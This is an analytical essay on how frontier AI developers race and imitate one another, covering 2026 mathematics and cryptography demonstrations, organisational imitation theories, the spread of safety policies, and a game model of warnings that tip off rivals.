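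The 2026 contest in Shanghai was more orderly. AI companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exams, had to answer within a time limit, and submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA News. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company that took part, said the rules strictly prohibited human help during the test. It and Huawei, also Chinese, were the first to announce results, and both reported perfect scores.

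The developers seem to have waited for the contest to finish. The exams were on 15 and 16 July and the event ended on 21 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). Huawei announced its score on a Wednesday, and the first Wednesday after the exams was 22 July. Better manners may explain the wait, but the developers also had less to gain from being first. The American investor Deedy Das gave the questions to four leading models and said they all scored 42 out of 42.

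Organizers of other contests took note of the 2025 dispute. The committee of the informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school students, learned the same month that sponsorship talks had led to invitations for AI companies to compete on site. One member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, according to the committee's minutes (IOI, 2025). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence wrote rules for a separate AI track in 2026. Its *Rules & Format* covers the publication of results.

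### Navier–Stokes

In the Olympiad case, one company changed a date. The Navier–Stokes case is much more serious because OpenAI redirected millions of dollars' worth of research after hearing a rumour about a rival.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the movement of fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the equations allow its speed to grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a "blowup". No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would show that the equations don't always describe real fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

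The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that solutions always stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on closely related questions with the help of AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration. OpenAI took it to be at least partly an Anthropic effort, an impression that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck blamed on Alpöge's social media posts.

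The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| 22 August | They have a version that Lean has checked |
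| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen and starts work |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Lean check complete; OpenAI contacts the pair |
| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. in New York | Buckmaster posts the pair's results |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof, about 12 hours later |

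OpenAI began with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Its agents were copies of the model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. It also set them some easier problems, including one on which about 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it, and gave them the Euler result to build on.

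The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Since the proof arrived on a Saturday, the first agents must have started between Tuesday morning and early Wednesday morning. OpenAI had heard the rumours on that Tuesday, so it acted on them in less than a day.

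OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million. The internal model's actual running cost could be quite different.

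### What OpenAI copied

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports a post in which Sam Altman said OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". The cost and timing of the attempt also suggest that the rumours prompted it, so this is the clearest case in 2025 or 2026 of a frontier developer changing its research because of what it thought a rival had done.

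OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on hard mathematics soon anyway. The company says that both the rumours and the model's sudden improvement inspired the effort. But the rumours determined when the effort began and made the Millennium problems the obvious target. They are probably also part of why OpenAI spent so much on the attempt.

The rumour was also wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, which is not a Millennium problem, though they said they also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. By the time OpenAI contacted them to propose a joint release and learned this, it had already produced a bigger result than theirs while racing to match the rumoured one.

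This race did not need a public demonstration to start. Willison compares it with computer security, citing Anil Madhavapeddy's recent point that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for someone to find it with AI agents. A rival that knows a solution exists has reason to think the search is worthwhile. In 2019, a company that heard a rumour of a solution would have had to find mathematicians with years of training in the subject. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

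Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge also felt pressure to publish sooner, after word of their progress had reached OpenAI. They had planned to keep working on a more elegant account of their proofs. Buckmaster said one of the three resulting papers "can only be described as AI slop" and apologised for it. The haste made the paper hard to read but did not affect the correctness of the Euler proof, which had already been confirmed in Lean.

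OpenAI's haste raises more concern about the model than about the proof. The company ran thousands of agents on a model it had begun training on 28 August, and it switched to a further trained version partway through. It says it kept the same strict monitoring and isolation it uses for all its frontier evaluations. If that is right, OpenAI didn't relax its usual precautions because of the race, but it did run a very new model at large scale within days.

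### The dispute over credit

OpenAI admits that it copied the goal. The parties dispute whether it also copied the method or benefited from the pair's unpublished work.

Buckmaster says that after OpenAI learned of the pair's work, it concentrated on "forcing", the method they were using, which relies on the outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave that force out when they state the problem because they assume it makes no difference. The pair had been using this unfashionable method for about a year, so it looks suspicious that OpenAI arrived at it within days of hearing rumours about their work. The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project.

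OpenAI denies seeing any of this work before the pair published it. It says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but calls this "unlikely". Brown added that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access.

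The shared method is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because both groups had a public source for it. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method over several years, and in 2023 they proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force. Quanta Magazine says that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four official versions of the problem, two of which include a force. An agent could therefore have found the method without Buckmaster's drafts.

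Press reports don't quite agree on how similar the proofs are. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different methods from the pair's, and OpenAI's Euler proof does indeed work without a force. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Altman said the approaches appeared different. TNW suggests that three facts would help settle the matter: which OpenAI products the pair used, whether the data from that use was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain.

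Buckmaster says that in private talks Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to co-author it. He apologised for the career remark, which he said he had withdrawn on the spot. Nobody independent has tested either account.

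The rivalry between the companies made an ordinary problem of credit harder to solve. Mathematicians who discover that they are working on the same thing often publish together or side by side. Bubeck said that one difficulty was how to offer OpenAI's internal model to an employee of its main competitor. OpenAI eventually recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem, claimed Navier–Stokes for itself, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. Other researchers now have a reason to be careful about what they type into a company's tools, since that company may compete with them.

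### From 722 manuscripts to VP ≠ VNP

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

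Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, a low rate of 0.4%, but that counts only errors serious enough to withdraw a paper over and obvious enough to find in a day. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves roughly 400 without it. Even at one paper a day, a specialist would need more than a year and a half of working days to check these. OpenAI saved time by publishing everything at once, but left this checking to other people.

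The decision to post hundreds of papers without machine checking is better evidence of escalation than the size of the release, which is weak evidence. OpenAI could have published the checked papers first and the rest as the checks came in. Competition may have discouraged that, because a rival might have announced in November a solution to a problem that OpenAI left off its October list. OpenAI may equally have wanted mathematicians to have the results as soon as possible.

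On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The two proofs establish that no procedure built from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in the field, at least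 for now.

Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture more than 45 years old, on the same day, which can't be a coincidence. But OpenAI is unlikely to have started its proof that day. Its Navier–Stokes proof had taken about 105 hours, including the Lean check, and its VP ≠ VNP proof also came with a Lean version. Unless its systems had become far faster since September, OpenAI already had the proof, or most of it, when Anthropic published.

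Most likely, both companies' models had become good enough to solve the problem that autumn, and OpenAI then chose its release date in response to Anthropic's. As with the Olympiad, the result would already have been finished and only its announcement brought forward. An earlier rumour could also have prompted one company to start work on the problem, as in September. The two companies might also have agreed on the date, though the record of the previous weeks makes that less likely.

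### What machine-checked proof can and can't prevent

Lean makes a false claim to have proved a theorem much harder to sustain, and it makes checking quick. The Lean work took 17 of the roughly 105 hours that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, or about 16%. A developer that skipped it would have gained less than a day and risked a public retraction of the most famous result in its history. Haste at the 2025 Olympiad was more harmful partly because the companies had written their proofs in ordinary language, so only people could grade them, and the graders were unavailable because they were at dinner.

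A program can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean. People still have to check that this statement means the same as the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine explains, and they may disagree about whether it was the right statement. OpenAI solved the Clay problem as written, but some experts may see the outside force as a loophole, according to Scientific American, and it is unclear whether the method can work without it.

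A checked proof also doesn't establish how the AI found it, which is the main thing a capability demonstration is supposed to show. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge said that the model had needed "very little human input". OpenAI's published account describes people choosing easier problems, moving agents between problems, swapping in a newer model and passing ideas between groups with the help of Codex. The theorem is still just as impressive, and the staff may have contributed no mathematics. But a reader who trusts the proof completely could still be misled about how independently the system worked, how much it cost or whether its training data contained someone else's ideas. Lean checks only the proof, so a company in a hurry can make misleading claims about all of these and still pass the check.

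### Breaking codes

A successful attack in cryptography is also often easy to confirm, but here the results can hurt people. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to effectively halve the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

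Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would reduce the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to its square root, 2^64.

Anthropic's attack came at a good time for defenders because nobody had deployed HAWK yet. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. Its designers withdrew it the day after the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). If the same weakness had turned up five years later in a method that banks and governments relied on, an announcement of this kind could have started a race between attackers and people installing replacements. A rumour might have been enough to start one, as with Navier–Stokes.

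In September, two companies' AI systems helped set records in factoring. RSA, an old and widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can split certain very large numbers into their two prime factors. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers that aren't used to protect any data. Since 2020, the largest number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

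Nobody can fake the factorization of a number into two primes, since anyone can multiply the primes and check that the product is the original number. Rushing to announce a factorization therefore doesn't make it less accurate.

The evidence suggests that Weis was answering Lu, but it is far from conclusive. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because if new records arrived at random about once every six years, the chance of a second within 16 days of the first would be about 0.7%. Weis's target also fits, since a researcher who wanted to beat Lu's record would choose a larger number from the same list.

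But a common cause explains all this just as well. In both cases AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and the work ran on idle machines. Once coding agents could do that, several people were likely to try it at about the same time, and everybody interested in factoring uses the same list. The second number needed about 2.6 times as much computing as the first, by the standard estimate for the best-known factoring method. A company with Anthropic's resources might be able to do this from scratch in sixteen days, but Weis could just as easily have been well under way when Lu announced. Lu's record may have influenced only how quickly Anthropic publicised its own. Using idle machines also costs little, so the effort itself is little evidence of a strategic decision by the company.

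Citing the record, Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. By the same standard estimate, breaking such a key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. Most websites stopped using 1024-bit keys years ago, but some older systems still use them. The next company that wants to beat the September record by a wide margin may therefore demonstrate an attack on a key size that is still in use.

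## Why organisations copy each other

Sam Altman said that OpenAI tried the Millennium problems because of a rumour about Anthropic. Companies rarely explain their motives this plainly, so outsiders usually have to guess why one announcement followed another. Sociologists and management researchers have studied copying between organisations for decades, including among television stations, colleges and banks. Their theories make different predictions about which rival will respond to a demonstration, how soon, and with what.

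### Three pressures towards sameness

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work are so alike. The usual answer was that organisations facing the same conditions settle on the same efficient design. DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations also adapt to one another and to common beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. They called the resulting likeness isomorphism and traced it to three pressures, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) review in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*.

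Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over an organisation, such as a government that attaches accounting rules to its grants. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas about the right way to do things, which people often learn in professional training and carry from job to job. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what will work copies one that seems to be doing well, and the resulting similarity is called mimetic isomorphism.

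Uncertainty about methods encourages copying because experiments are expensive and a rival's choice suggests what might work. Uncertainty about goals encourages it more, because an organisation with vague goals can't tell whether its own experiment worked, and copying a respected competitor is at least easy to defend. An AI developer that wants the top score on a benchmark knows when it has succeeded, but one deciding whether to withhold a dangerous model may want fewer cyberattacks, more trust from officials and more sales, with no agreed way to measure the result.

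One of DiMaggio and Powell's cases was WNET, a public television station in New York. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how government funding cuts left the station anxious not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. But the consultants were recommending the same few designs all over the country, so two of their clients could become identical without ever looking at each other. Shared causes like this make copying hard to prove among AI developers.

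Powell later limited the theory, and a slide from the 2023 lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited* summarises the argument. Where competition is fierce and eliminates poor performers, it is enough on its own to make organisations in the same niche similar. The three pressures matter where competition is weaker, and the mimetic one requires success to be ambiguous or unpredictable. Frontier developers compete fiercely on measured ability, so the theory does little to explain why they all train models to write code. It applies much better to access rules, safety policies and the style of announcements, which nobody knows how to score.

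Competition can also push organisations apart. Kraatz and Zajac (1996), cited by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, found that American colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured, because the colleges were competing to stand out. OpenAI both imitated and diverged in April 2026, when it followed the Mythos announcement with a wider access programme but objected to choosing defenders centrally.

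### Copying the common, the prestigious or the successful

In *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three ways organisations choose what to copy. In frequency imitation, an organisation copies practices that are very common. In trait imitation, it copies organisations with certain features, such as size or high status. In outcome imitation, it copies a practice that seems to have worked for another organisation.

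Haunschild and Miner tested the distinction on companies choosing an investment bank to advise on an acquisition, a good test because the banks are hard to compare in advance. Across 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, they found all three modes, each operating independently. Only highly visible outcomes led to outcome imitation. Uncertainty increased frequency imitation but affected the other two less consistently.

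Frequency imitation probably explains little about frontier developers' demonstrations. There are so few developers that a practice can't be very common until most of them have adopted it, and by then the race has largely happened. Trait imitation needs only one admired leader. It also tends to produce arbitrary similarities, which are the best evidence of copying, because an imitator that admires the whole company doesn't know which parts of its behaviour matter.

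Outcome imitation takes longer, because the imitator has to see the outcome first. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos, which was the most visible commercial result of its announcement. OpenAI can't have been copying that success on 14 April, a week after the announcement, though it could have been by June or August. Even if outcome imitation is common among AI developers, responses made within days of an announcement would not show it.

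### Information and rivalry

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based imitation, companies follow others that they believe have better information. In rivalry-based imitation, they copy competitors to keep level with them or to limit the rivalry between them.

A company that copied a rival because it took the rival's choice as evidence that the activity was worthwhile should stop when it learns that the rival was wrong. But a company that copied out of rivalry may carry on for as long as the activity impresses customers and investors, even if it privately thinks the activity is a waste of money. Correcting exaggerated claims is therefore less effective at stopping imitation driven by rivalry.

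OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes could have been motivated by information or by rivalry. The rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved was valuable information because it implied that AI could now solve problems of that difficulty, but it was also a rumour about OpenAI's main competitor. Altman's explanation, simple curiosity, fits both motives. A company interested only in information would have reacted just as strongly to the same rumour about a university. OpenAI apparently started no such effort after two Spanish mathematicians published a related result in 2023, but this is only weak evidence of rivalry, because their result was partial and OpenAI had no model at the time that could have built on it.

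### When it is rational to ignore your own evidence

Information-based imitation can lead a whole industry to make the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen. In an informational cascade, a decision-maker who has watched others does best to follow them, regardless of its own information.

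Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, decide in turn whether to withhold a powerful model and publish a warning about it. Before any research, this strategy is equally likely to work or fail, and it is worth adopting only if it is more likely to work than fail. Each developer does a private study that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Later developers can see what earlier ones did, but not the results of their studies.

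A has only its own study, so it goes ahead if the result is favourable. B can work out what A found. If B's study is favourable too, B also goes ahead. If B's study is unfavourable, the two studies cancel out, the odds are even again, and B tosses a coin.

Now suppose that A and B have both gone ahead and that C's study is unfavourable. C compares how likely this history is in each case:

- If the strategy works, the chance is 0.7 that A's study is favourable, 0.85 that B goes ahead (0.7 plus half of 0.3), and 0.3 that C's study is unfavourable. Multiplied together, these give 0.1785.
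- If the strategy fails, the same three chances are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.7, which give 0.1365.

The probability that the strategy works is then 0.1785 ÷ (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so C should go ahead despite its own evidence. Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper give the general formula as (p + 1)/3, where p is the reliability of each study. The probability exceeds one half whenever p does, so C would ignore an unfavourable study even if all three developers' studies were 99% reliable.

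C would have gone ahead whatever its study found, so a fourth developer learns nothing from C's decision and is in the same position C was. It also goes ahead whatever its own study finds, as does every developer after it. If each study is right 70% of the time, the industry ends up making the wrong choice about 25% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% for one developer working alone. Eleven developers who shared their studies and followed the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time.

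A respected leader makes the problem worse. If A's study is even slightly more reliable than the others, B copies A instead of tossing a coin, and the cascade starts after one announcement.

Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. Suppose someone publishes one more equally reliable study, and it is unfavourable. A later developer whose own study is also unfavourable would put the chance of success at about 36% and hold back. This is a reason to value public tests such as AISI's, since a single result may be enough to make developers use their own evidence again.

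In the model, the studies are free. If they cost money, C would have no reason to do one, since the result couldn't change its decision. This is the best reason in any of these theories to expect less careful checks on later demonstrations, but it concerns checks on whether a strategy is wise. A developer would still have to test whether its AI model could do what it was about to announce.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The first is that developers see only each other's actions, whereas a capability demonstration comes with evidence. A rival that can download a computer-checked proof doesn't have to infer that the theorem is true from OpenAI's announcement. A cascade is much more plausible for decisions whose reasons stay private, such as whether a warning is good for business. The second is that nobody gains or loses from what others do. Among competitors, announcing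 third is usually worth less than announcing first, which gives C a reason either to hurry or not to bother.

### Who is able to answer

Management researchers use the awareness, motivation and capability account to explain when companies respond to rivals. It holds that a company must notice a rival's action, have a reason to respond, and have the means. Chen, Su and Tsai (2007) used this account in *Competitive tension* to study the strain between two companies that is likely to end in one acting against the other. They found that how much tension managers and industry observers perceived depended on the rival's relative size, the number of competitive moves it made, and its capability to contest the company's position. These factors also interacted, so the effect of one could depend on the others.

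In *Does Rivals' Innovation Matter?*, Chen, Tribbitt and colleagues (2017) apply the account to research spending. They argue that a rival's heavy spending on research makes a company more aware of the threat and more inclined to release its own products. How strongly it reacts depends on the two companies' relative size and performance, and on how similar their strategies are.

OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description closely. They sell similar products and release models every few weeks, so each has good reason to watch the other. The account also explains why capability affects the speed of a response. In July 2025 Google DeepMind had a finished Olympiad result and could move its announcement in two days. In September 2026 OpenAI had a new model and enough computing power to start work on a rumour within a day. A smaller laboratory with the same rivalry might have heard the same rumour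 but lacked the means to respond.

The weakness of this account is that it fits nearly any response. A company that responded must have noticed its rival, wanted to respond and been able to, so cases in which a company did not respond are more informative. In 2025, Harmonic had an Olympiad result ready when OpenAI published before the agreed date. Harmonic must have known about OpenAI's announcement, but it kept to that date. On this account, it lacked the motivation to respond, perhaps because it valued its relationship with the organisers more than a week's publicity.

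### What the theories predict

None of these researchers was writing about AI announcements. Applied to them, their theories lead to quite different expectations.

| Theory | Who answers a demonstration | How soon | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimetic pressure | Developers unsure what success would look like | Over months, as a practice gains acceptance | Similar access rules, policies and style of announcement |
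| Frequency imitation | Latecomers | After most rivals have acted | The standard version |
| Trait imitation | Developers that look up to the leader | Any time after the leader acts | The leader's whole approach, including parts that don't matter |
| Outcome imitation | Any developer that saw the result | After the result is visible | The part that seems to have worked |
| Informational cascade | Developers that decide later | Abruptly, after one or two rivals act | The same choice, with little regard for their own evidence |
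| Rivalry-based imitation | The closest competitors | Within days or weeks | A match or a slight improvement, even at a loss |
| Awareness, motivation and capability | Rivals that notice, feel threatened and have the means | As fast as their resources allow | Whatever they can finish first |

The quick responses of 2025 and 2026 fit the last two rows best. They came from close competitors and usually consisted of work that was finished or nearly finished. OpenAI's narrow lead on CyberGym in June 2026 is the sort of small improvement rivalry would produce. Navier–Stokes is harder to place, because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a problem it could not be sure of solving.

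The theories that describe slower processes would explain changes that took months, such as the two companies' gradual move towards similar checks on who may use their riskiest models. A common cause is also most plausible for these changes, since governments, customers and technical progress all had time to influence both companies.

### The trouble with calling it imitation

In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein argued that researchers who used DiMaggio and Powell's theory had concentrated on mimetic pressure, and often credited it with the spread of a practice without ruling out coercive or normative pressure. One reason they gave, according to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, was that theories about power were out of fashion among North American social scientists. Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest another reason, that mimicry is easier to study with statistics.

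Adoption statistics can easily be mistaken for evidence of copying. An organisation may be more likely to adopt a practice as more others adopt it, but the same pattern would appear if a government were pressing the organisations one at a time, or if a professional body had recommended the practice to all of them. This is another instance of the reflection problem, with officials and professions as the hidden causes.

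Later work partly answers the objection. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a meta-analysis by Heugens and Lander (2009), which found that coercive, normative and mimetic pressures all make organisations more alike. This makes it unlikely that mimicry is only a mislabelled form of something else, but doesn't rule it out, because a meta-analysis relies on the labels used in the studies it pools.

Still and Strang (2009) followed a leading financial company's efforts to learn from other companies, and found that it chose to copy highly prestigious ones and those from which it had hired executives. AI researchers also move between rival laboratories, so hiring probably matters for imitation in AI too. Imitation through hiring is hard to classify, though, because a new recruit may bring a competitor's secrets or just the ordinary habits of the profession.

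Researchers don't agree on how to measure similarity between organisations. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) found that British public organisations largely complied with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common practice. Two AI developers could likewise both comply with a demand for safety testing but run quite different tests.

### How safety policies spread

Frontier safety policies show how hard it is to separate the three pressures in AI. In such a policy, a developer publicly states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will require before going further with a model that has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

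The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all require the developer to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. That idea is fairly specific, so its appearance in all three is stronger evidence of copying than a shared promise to be careful would be. Anthropic numbered its safety levels like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, OpenAI graded risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined its own "critical capability levels". If OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic, they used their own terms for the same basic design.

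Mimetic pressure should be strong for frontier safety policies. Nobody knew how to write one in 2023, and a successful one is hard to recognise because its main result is that a disaster doesn't happen. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was working on a policy, about five weeks after Anthropic published its own, so OpenAI has no public plan that predates Anthropic's.

But governments were pressing for the same thing. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind had released its framework days earlier. Neither government could force companies to sign, but few companies would want to be the only one to refuse.

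The developers also shared professional contacts. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, had worked with both companies and was promoting such policies across the industry. Like WNET's consultants, it could have made the developers more alike even if none had studied a competitor's policy.

The other companies probably took much of the design from Anthropic, while the summits gave them deadlines. This still counts as useful imitation, since a developer that published first gave officials an example to show the others. Without the summits, the other companies might have taken much longer or published something vaguer.

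Organisations can adopt a formal structure, such as a published policy, without the practice that should go with it. Organisational researchers call this decoupling. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, Westphal and Zajac (1997) studied long-term pay plans for chief executives and found that companies that adopted them late, under outside pressure, were less likely to implement them than early adopters. The companies that wrote safety policies only after promising to in Seoul may deserve similar suspicion. Organisations that decouple also try to avoid close inspection, so a developer's willingness to let outsiders check its compliance is a useful sign that it follows its policy.

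### Anthropic loosens its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, Anthropic would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". According to The Star, the company now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to do alone.

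This was a response to competitors, since Anthropic didn't want to hold back a model while others released theirs, but it was hardly a copy of any one of them. Anthropic had already added a footnote in October 2024 allowing for weaker safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025. It may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but its lawyers could also have thought of it independently, since it is an obvious precaution when rivals might not keep the same promise.

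In another episode that month, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, though critics thought the agreement allowed broad military use. A rival that steps in like this increases what a company loses by showing restraint, even though the rival isn't imitating anyone. Customers may offset some of that loss, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

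Anthropic's retreat could be unusually influential. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, Briscoe and Safford (2008) found that a controversial practice spreads when a committed opponent adopts it, because others take this as a sign that the controversy is over. Anthropic had long presented itself as the developer most concerned about safety. If even Anthropic makes its pledges depend on its competitors, other companies can do the same with little fear of criticism. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was only the most striking case.

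So far there is little evidence that other companies have followed Anthropic's retreat. In August 2026, six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI delayed its flagship model Astra because of the model's hacking skill. If OpenAI had taken the retreat as permission to relax, the Astra release would have been a good opportunity to do so.

But the retreat can weaken the industry's restraint even if other developers don't copy it. If every developer promised to delay dangerous models only while it was clearly ahead, the promise would bind at most one of them at a time, because only one can have a significant lead. It would bind none of them when the leading models are about equal, as AISI found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to be at hacking in the spring of 2026.

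## Models of revealing progress to a rival

A developer that promises to hold back only while it is clearly ahead needs to know how far ahead it is, and its rivals' announcements are one of the few ways to find out. Economists have modelled how a competitor responds when a company reveals its progress. In some models the competitor speeds up, and in others it slows down or gives up, depending mainly on what it learns and what it could still win.

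The closest to the Mythos announcement is Ding's model, in which a warning to defenders also tips off a rival.

### Two laboratories and a hidden danger

The model has two laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, which B can't see. "Advanced" means that A has passed a technical milestone but B could still catch up and take business from it.

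If laboratory A has found a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real but contains no technical instructions or performance figures. Defenders respond by reducing the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. Laboratory B then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up makes the accident more likely.

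B can learn something about A's progress from the warning because dangerous abilities are found more often in advanced projects. Let q be the probability that A is advanced, given that it has found a danger. In Ding's example, q is 70%, compared with 10% for a laboratory that has found none.

A confirmed danger also makes rushing riskier for B. In the example, speeding up lowers B's payoff by 3 units, plus another 3 in expected accident losses if the danger is confirmed. Catching up is worth 10 if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. After a warning, B gains 4 by speeding up if A is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't. B breaks even when it is 60% sure that A is advanced, which gives a threshold of u = (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. Before it hears any news, B expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule.

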